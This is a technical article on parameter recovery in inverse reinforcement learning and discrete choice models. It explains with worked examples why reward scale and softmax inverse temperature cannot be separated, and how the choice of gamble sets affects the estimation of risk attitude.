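# Trade-offs between reward scale, choice noise and discounting in parameter recovery studies

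## Inferring rewards from noisy choices and testing the fit by simulation

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers preferences from behaviour. It starts with a record of what a person or agent did and looks for a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. Economists do much the same as IRL in discrete choice modelling, and psychologists fit closely related models to the choices people make in learning and gambling experiments. Researchers in all of these fields observe choices but not rewards, so they have to infer both the rewards and how reliably the chooser acts on them from the same data.

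In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) identify Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Its developers used 110 million trips to fit a route preference function with 360 million parameters, covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Economists more often want to predict behaviour under a policy that nobody has tried, such as a lower Danish tax on new cars. Those predictions can be wrong if several sets of rewards fit the observed choices equally well.

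### From values to choices and back

People who face the same two options twice do not always pick the same one, so a model needs a rule that turns values into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax (or Boltzmann) choice rule, under which an option's choice probability is proportional to exp(β × its value). For two options A and B whose values differ by ΔV = V(A) − V(B), this comes to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔV))

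The multiplier β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the chooser picks each option with probability 0.5, and as β grows the chooser picks the better option more consistently. Papers also call β sensitivity, rationality or choice consistency, and some report the temperature, τ = 1/β, instead. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.8 and another pays 1 with probability 0.2, and a player has learned these values, so ΔV = 0.6. With β = 3 the exponent is −1.8, exp(−1.8) is 0.165, and the player picks the better machine with probability 1/1.165 = 0.86. With β = 1 the probability is 0.65.

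β has different interpretations in economics and IRL. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust describe it, the chooser always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a random component that the chooser can see and the researcher can't. If those components follow an extreme value distribution with scale σ, the researcher sees softmax choices with β = 1/σ. In the IRL version, the agent has a direct preference for varied choices. Both versions give the same choice probabilities. In practice, "noise" covers whatever the rest of the model fails to explain. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) gives the example of a player who habitually presses the left button. If the model has no term for this habit, the fit treats it as noise, which makes the estimate of β less accurate.

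Researchers usually fit such a model by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each choice the person made, just as the probability of three heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Over a couple of hundred choices, the product becomes too small for a computer to handle accurately, so software adds up logarithms instead. If the slot-machine player picks the better machine 86 times in 100 and the researcher already knows that ΔV = 0.6, the likelihood is highest where P = 0.86, which means β = ln(0.86/0.14)/0.6, or about 3.0. Most models have no such formula, so an algorithm has to start from a guess and adjust the parameters to increase the likelihood. It may stop at a local maximum that is not the highest one.

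Many choices also have delayed consequences. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of value one step ahead. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the value of the action that leads there. In a sequential problem, the softmax rule uses the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. (Economists often write β for the discount factor, which makes it easy to misread papers across fields.) Rawat and Rust note that researchers often treat the discount factor as known and only sometimes estimate it. When they do estimate it, they have to infer the rewards, the noise and the discount factor from the same choices.

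### Parameter recovery

A fitting algorithm usually returns parameter estimates even when the data cannot support them. Parameter recovery tests whether the data can support the estimates in the most favourable case, where the model is true. The researcher simulates choices from a model with known parameters, fits the same model to those choices and compares the estimates with the known values.

1. Choose the true values. Wilson and Collins advise matching the range of the estimates from real data, or of earlier studies, and covering as wide a range as possible when the model is new. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses* describes a stricter version, which takes the estimates from real participants as the truth for the simulated ones.
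2. Simulate choices in the real design, with the same options, payoffs and number of trials as the actual experiment.
3. Refit the model with the code intended for the real data, starting the search from several different guesses and keeping the fit with the highest likelihood.
4. Repeat with freshly simulated choices, many times over.
5. Compare the estimates with the truth.

Wilson and Collins ran the test on the two slot machines above. Their simulated player starts without knowing the payoffs and learns them from outcomes. A second parameter, the learning rate, sets how far each outcome moves the player's estimate of a machine's value. They simulated 1,000 trials and repeated this 1,000 times with new values of both parameters. Recovery of β was good when β was between about 1 and 10. Outside that range, both β and the learning rate were recovered less accurately. A thousand trials is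 a lot, so recovery should be worse in an experiment with only 200.

When recovery fails, the cause may be a bug in the code, which Wilson and Collins say is fairly likely in their experience. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, list other causes: too little data for the number of parameters, parameters that are not sufficiently independent of one another, and a task that varies too little in the aspect a parameter governs. Because some parameters of a model may recover while others do not, as *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* warns, a single verdict on the whole model is too coarse.

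The test is especially useful when the true reward is unknown, as it is for a pedestrian but not for a robot whose reward function an engineer wrote. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted IRL models to 52 people crossing a simulated road, and tried to infer both each person's reward and how many steps ahead they were planning. Different pairings of a reward with a way of planning can produce the same behaviour, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that either was inferred correctly. They therefore used each person's fitted model to simulate crossings of the same roads, then refitted part of the model to the simulated crossings. The rank correlation between the generating and recovered values was 0.90 for the shift in a person's planning depth near a vehicle, and 0.59 for the variability of planning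 depth across situations.

Kim and colleagues then simulated people whose planning depth didn't respond to the situation at all, so their true variability was zero. Refitting still gave a median variability of 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the models fitted to real people. Kim and colleagues could not have found this bias from the real data, because nobody knows a real pedestrian's true variability. The bias affects how to interpret the link with anxiety, because variability was the measure that correlated with anxiety, and the simulated people with zero true variability produced a correlation of nearly the same size. The test has a large gap, because it held the policies for each planning depth fixed and refitted only the component that chooses between depths. It therefore doesn't show whether the data could recover the reward itself.

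Successful recovery from simulated data shows how well a method works at best, since real people behave less regularly than any model of them. It also doesn't show that a parameter measures a stable personal trait. Eckstein and colleagues, in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 participants three learning tasks in one session and found that decision-noise parameters carried over only partly between tasks, while learning rates showed no evidence of carrying over.

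### What to compare

The estimates in Step 5 can be compared with the truth in at least three ways, which measure different things. To illustrate the difference with an invented example, suppose a driver chooses between two routes on 100 trips, and on every trip one route saves both time and distance. The reward is the weighted sum of time saved and distance saved, with a true weight of 0.5 on each, and β is fixed at 1. On half of the trips the better route saves 1.1 units of time and 0.9 of distance, and on the other half it saves 0.9 of time and 1.1 of distance. The saving is therefore always worth 1.0, and the driver takes the better route 73% of the time.

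If the same driver is simulated many times, the bias of a weight's estimate is its average signed error, and the spread is how much it varies from one simulated dataset to the next. The standard large-sample formula gives each weight's estimate a standard deviation of 1.13, which is far too large to estimate a weight whose true value is 0.5. This figure doesn't show why the spread is so large.

**Correlation between true and recovered values.** Researchers simulate many drivers with different weights and plot the estimated weights against the true ones. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge define parameter recovery by this correlation and add that there is no hard cutoff for a sufficient value. The correlation shows whether the fit can rank drivers, and it depends on how much the simulated drivers differ as well as on how large the errors are.

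**Correlation between the errors of two estimates.** If we again simulate one driver with fixed weights many times, the errors in the time and distance weights have a correlation of −0.98. When the fit overstates how much the driver cares about time, it understates the concern for distance by almost the same amount. The sum of the two weights has a spread of only 0.23, so the data determine the total quite well but provide almost no information about how it is split between time and distance.

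Only the correlation between errors shows the trade-off directly. Wilson and Collins recommend a similar check, drawing the true values independently and looking for correlations among the recovered ones. This is sensible, but differences between the simulated people dilute the correlation. If each driver makes 2,000 trips and the true weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, true and recovered values correlate at about 0.9. The two recovered weights then correlate at only about −0.2, even though the errors for a typical driver correlate at −0.98.

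Holding the true parameters fixed means repeating the simulation at the same values, with new simulated choices each time. Refitting the same choices only tests whether the search algorithm is stable. *Neural implementation of computational mechanisms underlying the continuous trade-off*, a study of cooperation and competition, used six sets of parameter values with ten repetitions each and found high recoverability in almost all cases. Ten repetitions can expose a gross failure, but they are too few to measure a correlation between estimation errors, since ten pairs of unrelated numbers will quite often correlate at about 0.5 by chance.

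### Two kinds of non-identifiability

Parameters are structurally non-identifiable when different values of them give exactly the same choice probabilities, so more data of the same kind cannot separate them. The simplest case is adding a constant to every value. If the slot machines are worth 5.8 and 5.2 to the player instead of 0.8 and 0.2, ΔV is still 0.6 and every choice probability stays the same. Rawat and Rust state the general result for sequential choice, which is that we can infer only the differences between action values from choice probabilities. Reward scale and β also trade off perfectly, because multiplying every reward by a positive number c and dividing β by c leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

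Parameters are practically non-identifiable when different values give such similar choice probabilities that a realistic dataset cannot separate them, although a large enough one could. This can happen with very consistent choosers because, as Wilson and Collins point out, very large values of β lead to almost identical behaviour in most experiments. With ΔV = 0.6, a player with β = 10 picks the worse machine about once in 400 choices and a player with β = 20 about once in 160,000. In an experiment of 100 choices, the first player has a 78% chance of making no mistakes, and we couldn't tell the two players apart from a flawless record. We could with ten thousand choices, because we would expect about 25 mistakes from the first player and none from the second.

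Both problems produce a likelihood ridge, a line or curve of parameter values along which the log-likelihood is equal or almost equal. For the driver, the ridge is the line where the two weights sum to 1. Moving along it from the true weights (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), where the driver doesn't care about distance at all, lowers the log-likelihood of 100 choices by only 0.1 on average. Moving equally far off the ridge, to (1, 1), lowers it by about 8. If every trip saved exactly equal amounts of time and distance, the ridge would be perfectly flat and the non-identifiability would be structural.

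More data of the same kind make a nearly flat ridge steeper on all sides without changing its direction. Increasing the number of trips from 100 to 2,000 cuts the spread of each weight from 1.13 to 0.25, but the error correlation stays at −0.98. Using more informative trips helps far more than adding trips. If half of the 100 trips offered a route that saved 2 units of time and no distance, and the other half one that saved 2 units of distance and no time, the driver would still take the better route 73% of the time, but the spread of each weight would be 0.16 and the errors would be uncorrelated.

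## Why reward scale and inverse temperature cannot both be estimated

The perfect trade-off between reward scale and β follows directly from the softmax rule. Let r_i be the number that the researcher writes down for the outcome of option i, and let the option be worth c × r_i to the chooser, where c is the reward scale. The rule then gives

P(i) = exp(βc r_i) / Σ_j exp(βc r_j)

β and c appear only as a product. Any two pairs with the same cβ give every option the same probability, and so every dataset the same likelihood.

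If someone with inverse temperature β = 1 chooses among three options worth 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which sum to 11.107, so the choice probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. If the options are worth 0, 2 and 4 and β is 0.5, the exponents are again 0, 1 and 2, so the probabilities are the same. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the two cases as a highly rational agent playing for low stakes and a highly irrational one playing for high stakes.

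This is partly a matter of units. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent doesn't care whether its reward is in dollars or cents. If the agent always takes the best option, the scale has no effect on its behaviour. For a softmax chooser, a β of 1 per dollar is equivalent to a β of 0.01 per cent. This becomes a problem when a researcher wants to interpret c as how much someone wants the reward and β as how reliably they act on it, because the choices determine only the product βc, not the two values separately.

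### What a fit with both parameters free returns

It helps to work with log c and log β, because the log-likelihood then depends only on their sum. The information matrix measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak, and its inverse gives the variances of the estimates in large samples. For n choices from the same set of options it is

n × (cβ)² × Var(r) × [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

where Var(r) is the variance of the rewards under the choice probabilities. In the example above cβ = 1 and Var(r) = 0.424, so with 200 choices all four entries equal 84.9.

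Because the matrix's four entries are equal, one eigenvalue is zero and the other is 169.8. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the flat likelihood ridge, where log c and log β change by equal amounts in opposite directions. The other corresponds to the direction in which they rise together. The matrix has no inverse, so separate standard errors for c and β don't exist, although software may print some because of rounding. The standard error of log(cβ) is 1/√84.9 = 0.11, so 200 choices determine the product cβ to within about 11%. With 20,000 choices, this falls to about 1%, but c and β still can't be estimated separately because one eigenvalue remains exactly zero.

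The separate values that an optimizer returns for c and β depend on where it starts. Suppose the true values are c = 1 and β = 4, and there are enough data to determine their product almost perfectly. Gradient ascent on the likelihood in log parameters changes log c and log β by equal amounts, so the ratio c/β stays at its starting value. Starting from (c, β) = (1, 1), the search ends at (2, 2). Starting from (9, 1), it ends at (6, 0.67). The same search on the raw parameters would go from (9, 1) to about (8.96, 0.45). If a recovery study starts every search at (1, 1), its estimates will look precise because they are all about (2, 2), but the true values are (1, 4).

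Bounds and priors have a similar effect. If the code restricts c to between 0 and 1 and β to between 0 and 5, only the part of the ridge with β between 4 and 5 remains, and both estimates look quite good. If the researcher instead puts independent normal priors centred on zero on log c and log β, the most probable pair depends on the prior widths. It is (2, 2) when the standard deviations are equal, and about (1.32, 3.03) when the prior on log c is half as wide as the prior on log β. If both standard deviations are 1, the uncertainty about log c falls from 1 to 0.71 once the data have determined the product, and more data will not reduce it further.

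This is not a problem for a researcher who only wants ratios between parameters. In *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, van Maanen and Miletić (2020) deliberately fitted a model of choices and response times without setting its scale. They restarted the search at least 500 times, then divided the estimates by the parameter they chose as the unit.

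Virk and colleagues measured the error caused by assuming the wrong temperature. They simulated games in which two players with opposed interests each chose among ten actions, and the payoffs were weighted sums of five features. The vector of true weights had length 1, and the true temperature τ was 2. After 10,000 observed plays, a method that assumed the correct τ missed the true weights by 0.14 on average, while assuming τ = 1 gave an error of 0.50 and assuming τ = 4 gave an error of 1.04. Pure rescaling would produce almost exactly the same errors for the two wrong temperatures, because halving the assumed τ halves the estimated weights, which moves a vector of length 1 by 0.5, and doubling it doubles the weights, which moves the vector by 1.

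Virk and colleagues' own method doesn't assume a value for the temperature τ, and its error was 0.12. They call this joint recovery of the rewards and the temperature, which overstates the result because the estimate of τ depends on an assumed length for the weights. The method first estimates the weights divided by τ, by least squares. It then calculates τ by assuming that the true weights have length 1, as they did in this simulation. In a second simulation, the true length was 5 and they tried assumed lengths from 0.5 to 50. The relative sizes of the weights stayed accurate throughout, but the estimated temperature rose in proportion to the assumed length, from about 0.2 to about 20 for a true value of 2.

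### Learning from outcomes

In a learning experiment the player builds up values trial by trial, so the reward scale enters through the learning rule. After each outcome r, the usual rule moves the value V of the chosen option part of the way towards the reward:

V ← V + η(cr − V)

Here η is the learning rate. Van Maanen and Miletić divide both sides by c. With U = V/c, this gives U ← U + η(r − U), which doesn't contain c. If V starts at c times U, it stays at c times U on every later trial, and the exponent in the softmax rule is βV = βcU. So choice probabilities again depend only on the product βc. For any history of choices and outcomes, the two versions of the model give the next choice the same probability, so they also give whole sequences of choices the same probability.

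Suppose η = 0.3 and a player gets a reward of 1 from a machine and then nothing. The machine's value goes from 0 to 0.3 and then down to 0.21. If rewards are ten times as large, it goes to 3 and then 2.1. A player with β = 3 in the first case and one with β = 0.3 in the second both have exponents of 0.9 and 0.63.

(van Maanen and Miletić print their final choice rule with β divided by the reward weight, and they interpret a correlation with β as a correlation with that ratio. This looks like a slip, because their learning rule implies the product. It matters for interpretation, since a larger reward weight makes choices more consistent, just as a larger β does.)

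The learning rate remains identified. In the example, the unrewarded trial reduces the value to 70% of what it was, and this fraction is 1 − η whatever the scale. The learning rate can still be hard to estimate in practice. With slow learning, n rewards in a row bring the value to roughly η × n × c, so η acts almost like another multiplier. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* reports a strong anti-correlation between learning rate and softmax temperature in a task with deterministic outcomes, and could not estimate both. It fixed the learning rate at 0.06 and repeated the analysis with six rates between 0.01 and 0.20. A task with more varied outcomes could reduce this practical non-identifiability, but no task can reduce the trade-off between c and β.

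### Policies over several steps

IRL usually deals with sequences of actions, which require a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's policy follows from its reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common models: optimal behaviour, Boltzmann-rational behaviour and maximum causal entropy. The scale problem appears in the last two, which include noise.

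A Boltzmann-rational agent works out the value of each action on the assumption that it will act optimally from then on, and applies the softmax rule to those values. The optimal action values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Now multiply every reward by c. The maximum of c times some numbers is c times their maximum, so cQ satisfies the new equation, and the equation has only one solution. All action values therefore grow by the factor c, and dividing β by c restores the original policy.

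A maximum-entropy agent takes its own future randomness into account. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give its action values as the solution of

Q(s, a) = E[R + (γ/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′))]

β now appears inside the planning equation as well as in the choice rule. Replace R by cR, β by β/c and Q by cQ. The exponents inside the sum don't change, and the factor in front of the logarithm becomes γc/β, so the whole right-hand side is c times what it was. The policy depends on (β/c) × cQ = βQ, which is the same as before. For example, a state that offers a choice between rewards of 0 and 1 is worth log(1 + e) = 1.313 when β = 1. If the rewards are 0 and 2 and β is 0.5, it is worth 2 × log(1 + e) = 2.627, twice as much.

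*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that behaviour identifies r/τ, but that choices alone do not identify an unknown τ. Its method sets τ = 1. Another value would rescale the rewards and the value differences without changing their signs or order, so the optimal policy would stay the same. The choice of τ therefore does not matter if the learned reward is used only to compute that policy. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route and activity choice, gives the same equivalence between rescaling the reward and changing the noise scale.

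Skalse and colleagues prove exactly which changes to a reward leave a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy the same. Multiplication by a constant is not one of them, but only because their theorem takes β as given. If β is known, a preference of 73% to 27% between two actions corresponds to a value difference of 1/β. They note that noisy comparisons of this kind carry cardinal information about the reward, while noiseless comparisons carry only its order. When β is unknown, the choices determine only the ratios between value differences, because a change in reward scale can be offset by a change in β.

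Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward of an entropy-regularized agent up to an additive constant. Virk and colleagues point out that this resolves an additive ambiguity, but the scale ambiguity is multiplicative. The proof above holds with the same c in every environment, so if (R, β) fits the behaviour in all of them, (cR, β/c) does too.

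### What breaks the equivalence

The proofs hold only if the reward scale c multiplies every quantity measured in units of reward. If one of those quantities stays fixed when c changes, a fit can separate c from the inverse temperature β. Whether the resulting estimate is meaningful depends on why that quantity is fixed.

A common constraint in economics is to set the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, to zero. This doesn't set the scale, because c × 0 is still 0. The example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 already met this constraint. The constraint does remove the freedom to add a constant to every reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that adding a constant is safe only when something controls the length of the episode. Otherwise, an agent that gets an extra unit of reward at every step has a reason to take a longer trip.

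To separate β from the reward scale, we need a known non-zero difference between two rewards, because the softmax rule uses only differences. A single known non-zero reward is not enough. Suppose option A is worth 5 and the chooser prefers B 73% of the time. We learn only that β × (r_B − 5) = 1, so B could be worth 6 with β = 1, or 7 with β = 0.5. Money supplies such a difference if the person also chooses between a dollar and nothing, and if the model counts these as exactly 1 and 0. Someone who takes the dollar 73% of the time has β = 1 per dollar. If the same person takes a mug over nothing 88% of the time, then β times the mug's value is 2, so the mug is worth $2.

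The person's choices about dollars are evidence about what the mug is worth in dollars, but they don't show whether someone with a low β is careless or just not very interested in a dollar. Van Maanen and Miletić make the same argument about points in an experiment, since 100 points may not be equally valuable to every participant. If the model also has a free weight on money, the known amounts no longer help, and a change in reward scale can again be fully offset by a change in β.

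Fixed initial values are a less obvious way to make reward scale and inverse temperature distinguishable. Many learning models start every option at a fixed value such as 0.5, whatever the reward scale. Suppose two machines start at 0.5, η = 0.3, and the player tries machine A once. With c = 1 and β = 3, the probability of choosing A again is 0.61 after a reward and 0.39 after no reward. With c = 2 and β = 1.5, the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.44. The product cβ is 3 in both cases, but the choice probabilities differ, so enough data would separate the two players.

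But this is mostly an effect of the formula. Comparing how people react to the first reward and the first disappointment gives evidence about what fraction of the full reward they expected. A player who expects a machine to pay out half the time starts at half of what the reward is worth to them, which is 0.5c, not 0.5. Because the model fixes the starting value at 0.5, it turns a measure of optimism into an estimate of reward scale. That estimate would be informative only if the researcher had separately measured the player's expectations in the same units. It also depends on very few trials, because the starting value's weight is multiplied by 0.7 each time the player chooses the machine and is below 3% after ten choices.

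The equivalence between reward scale and inverse temperature is exact again if the values start at zero or if the initial value is another free parameter. Researchers have reason to doubt any fixed starting value. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* describes a recovery analysis that combined five initial values from 0 to 1 with seven pairs of learning rates and simulated 30 datasets for each combination.

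The last case comes up when someone combines a maximum-entropy planner with a separate choice rule. The code computes action values with the internal temperature fixed at 1, then passes them to a softmax with its own free β. For example, an agent with no discounting can stop and collect 1, or move on to a state that offers a choice between 0 and 1. Moving on is worth log(1 + e) = 1.313, so with β = 1 the agent moves on with probability 0.58. Doubling all the rewards and halving β lowers that probability to 0.52, because the value of stopping doubles to 2 but the value of moving on rises only to log(1 + e²) = 2.127, which is less than double its earlier value (2.627).

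The extra value of moving on is a bonus for keeping options open, and it shrinks relative to the rewards as they grow. An agent that seems to like having options will therefore get a low estimate of the reward scale, c. The choices contain information about how strong this preference is relative to the rewards, but the scale itself depends on the programmer's decision to set the internal temperature to 1. If that temperature is also free, multiplying all rewards by c and dividing both inverse temperatures by c leaves every probability unchanged. Without separate evidence for the internal temperature, the estimate of c is therefore an artifact of the formula.

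### A reward sensitivity that recovered poorly

Many psychologists avoid the redundancy by fixing β at 1 and estimating only c, which they call "reward sensitivity". *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* reports that models with a reinforcement sensitivity generally had better recoverability than models with a softmax temperature. When there is one kind of reward and values start at zero, the two versions are the same model, so any advantage must come from something else, such as the priors, separate sensitivities for wins and losses, or the number of other parameters.

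Dropping β doesn't guarantee good recovery. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave five tasks to 548 people online and fitted five models to each task. They tested recovery for the best model of each task, using the participants' estimates as the true values. Most parameters recovered with correlations above 0.75. The lowest correlation was about 0.46, for reward sensitivity in a task about reward bias, so the recovered values shared only about a fifth of their variance with the true ones.

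The trade-off between c and β doesn't seem to explain this, because the model doesn't seem to contain both. Pike and colleagues list a learning rate, a reward sensitivity, an instruction sensitivity and an initial value as its four parameters, but no inverse temperature. They also say that reward sensitivities and inverse temperatures play similar roles across their models, which is consistent with one replacing the other here.

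The design of the task suggests other causes. On each trial, a cloud of moving dots showed which of two slot machines was plugged in. Choosing that machine could produce a reward, with a probability of 30% for the rich machine and 10% for the lean one. Only 40 of the 100 trials could produce a reward. Participants also knew in advance which machine was richer, so learned reward explains less of their choices. Reward sensitivity may also trade off against the learning rate or the initial value, for the reasons given above. Correlated estimation errors would reveal such a trade-off.

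In the same task, three of the four parameters had an estimated test–retest reliability of zero over two weeks, so the problem probably isn't confined to one badly chosen scale. The problem also affected a clinical result. Pike and colleagues predicted that people with less motivation and interest would have lower reward sensitivity, and a simple correlation of −0.10 supported this (p = 0.02). When they estimated the relationship inside the model, which accounts for the uncertainty in each person's parameter, the estimate was 0.016 with a standard deviation of 0.427.

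## Risk attitude and choice consistency in gambles

Choice data can separate β from a person's attitude to risk, though usually poorly, whereas no amount of data can separate β from reward scale. Many studies of risk-taking assume that an amount of money x has utility u(x) = x^a. If the utility exponent a is 1, utility is proportional to money and the chooser cares only about a gamble's average payoff. If a is below 1, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, which makes the chooser risk-averse. With a = 0.8, for example, 50 for certain has a utility of 50^0.8 = 22.9, while a 50% chance of 100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100^0.8 = 19.9. If a is above 1, the chooser is risk-seeking. With a = 1.2, the same two options have utilities of 109.3 and 125.6.

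Raising a in this example changed which option is better, but it also made both utilities about five or six times as large. The exponent therefore also acts as a reward scale, so someone with a larger a needs a smaller β to choose as consistently as someone with a smaller a.

The log-odds of choosing one gamble over another are β × ΔU(a), where ΔU(a) is the difference in expected utility. With only one pair of gambles, many combinations of a and β can produce the observed log-odds. With two pairs, β cancels and the ratio of their log-odds is ΔU₁(a)/ΔU₂(a). If this ratio changes with a, enough choices will determine a and then β. The model is therefore identifiable in principle, but the ratio may hardly change over the whole plausible range of a, which would make both parameters hard to estimate.

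### Opposite attitudes to risk, nearly identical choices

Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, give an example with two pairs of gambles from the research literature:

- A pays 18 with a 37% chance and otherwise 41. B pays 8 with a 2% chance and otherwise 56.
- C pays 27 with a 76% chance and otherwise 47. D pays 29 with a 12% chance and otherwise 45.

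They compare a risk-averse person, who has a = 0.8 and β = 0.12, with a risk-seeking person, who has a = 1.2 and β = 0.0188. Both choose B over A about 74% of the time and D over C about 63% of the time. The full calculation is:

| | Risk-averse (a = 0.8, β = 0.12) | Risk-seeking (a = 1.2, β = 0.0188) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility of B minus utility of A | 8.61 | 56.84 |
| Multiplied by β | 1.034 | 1.069 |
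| Probability of choosing B | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Utility of D minus utility of C | 4.43 | 27.58 |
| Multiplied by β | 0.532 | 0.519 |
| Probability of choosing D | 63.0% | 62.7% |

The higher exponent makes the utility differences 6.6 and 6.2 times as large, but the risk-seeking person's β is smaller by a factor of 6.4, which almost exactly cancels the increase. The ratio that identifies a is 1.94 for one person and 2.06 for the other. Even a researcher who knew that one of the two descriptions was correct would need roughly 40,000 repetitions of each pair to pick the right one 95% of the time.

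These gambles contain so little information because B and D are much better on average. B has an expected payoff of 55 against 32 for A, and D has 43 against 32 for C. B has a higher expected utility than A for every positive a, and C has a higher expected utility than D only when a reaches about 30. Within any sensible range of a, a person's attitude to risk changes only how much better B and D are, and a change in β can offset that.

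A choice between 50 for certain and a 50% chance of 100 is far more informative. The risk-averse person takes the certain 50 in 59% of cases and the risk-seeking person in 42%, so about 100 repetitions would be enough to tell them apart. β scales the log-odds but can't change their sign, so no value of β makes someone with a = 0.8 prefer this gamble.

### Recovery from 60 choices

Olschewski and colleagues ran a parameter recovery study to measure how much the choice of gambles matters. They simulated a risk-averse person (a = 0.8) and a risk-seeking one (a = 1.2), each making 60 choices, and repeated this 10,000 times. They set β so that about 80% of choices went to the option with the higher expected utility. This is in line with experiments in which people see the same gambles twice and repeat their choice about 75 to 85% of the time. When they refitted the parameters, they started the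 search at the true values.

Olschewski and colleagues compared three sets of gambles. In the random set, they drew all amounts and probabilities at random. The no-dominance set, used in many earlier studies, leaves out pairs with very unequal expected payoffs and pairs in which one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. The switching set, which they designed themselves, contains only pairs for which the better gamble depends on a, with the switch falling between a = 0.2 and a = 2.8. The table gives averages over the two simulated people, with errors as percentages of the true values.

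| | Random | No-dominance | Switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias in a | about 10% | 2% | under 1% |
| Average absolute error in a | 46% | 21% | 12% |
| Estimates of a that miss by more than 0.2 | 72% | 42% | 17% |
| Bias in β | over 400% | over 100% | about 40% |
| Average absolute error in β | 447% | 168% | 76% |

An error of 0.2 is enough to make a person with a = 0.8 look risk-neutral. Olschewski and colleagues estimate that about 35% of fits with the random set put a person in the wrong category. For the risk-averse person, the middle 95% of estimates of a ran from 0.24 to 2.33 with random gambles and from 0.56 to 1.07 with switching gambles. Even the best set therefore leaves some doubt about whether an individual is risk-averse.

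The switching set does best because every choice in it gives evidence about *a* that can't be attributed to β instead. In a random set, most pairs have the same better option at every plausible *a*, so picking that option gives little information about *a*. Only an extreme *a* or more noise can explain picking the other one.

The errors in β are much larger than those in a, and they are mostly in one direction. In the example with gambles A to D, β fell by a factor of 6.4 as a rose by 0.4. At that rate, β comes out about 37% too low if the estimate of a is 0.1 too high, and about 59% too high if it is 0.1 too low. Because the overestimates are larger, the average β is too high even if the errors in a are symmetric. With the spread of a in the switching set, this effect alone would inflate β by roughly 20%.

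In the random set, a varies about four times as much, which has a very large effect on β. As a approaches zero, every amount has a utility close to 1, the differences between gambles vanish, and β has to grow without limit to explain any consistency in choices. For both simulated people, the middle 95% of β estimates extends to 20 times the true value. The search algorithm seems to have capped the estimates there. If so, the average bias of over 400% depends partly on the cap, and shows only that β was practically impossible to estimate.

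### How much information a set of gambles contains

Researchers can also compare sets of gambles without fitting a model. Olschewski and colleagues did this with measures from Broomell and Bhatia's *Parameter recovery for decision modeling using choice data* (2014). The measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which the log-likelihood of the true parameter values exceeds that of some other values. For the two people above, the divergence is only about 0.00014 for one choice from each pair of gambles, which is why distinguishing them would take so many repetitions.

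Olschewski and colleagues evaluated each set of gambles by drawing two combinations of a and β at random from plausible ranges, calculating the divergence between their predictions, and repeating this 100,000 times. The resulting multivariate parameter discrimination was 40 for the random set, 86 for the no-dominance set and 191 for the switching set. It was 172 for a popular list of gambles by Holt and Laury, rescaled and repeated to give 60 choices. These figures depend on the assumed ranges of a and β, but the ranking agrees with the recovery results.

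The univariate version assigns part of this total to each parameter. If D(a, β) is the discrimination when both parameters differ between the two combinations, and D(a) and D(β) are the discriminations when only one of them does, the share of a is

½ × [D(a, β) − D(β)] + ½ × D(a)

This averages what a adds when β already differs and what a contributes alone. In the switching set, a's share of the total is 188.3 and β's is only 2.7. To find the proportion of a parameter's discrimination that is lost because the other parameter is unknown, divide its share by its discrimination when the other is fixed, and subtract the result from 1. The loss is only 1% for risk attitude (a) but 35% for consistency (β), so not knowing a seriously impairs the measurement of β.

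### Why the correlation survives better gambles and more data

In the random set, the estimates of a and β had a correlation of −0.68 and a rank correlation of −0.90. The rank correlation measures how consistently one estimate falls as the other rises. It is stronger because the likelihood ridge is curved. β falls by a roughly constant percentage for each step in a, and an ordinary correlation measures only the straight-line part of that relationship. The correlations were similar in the no-dominance set and slightly higher in the switching set.

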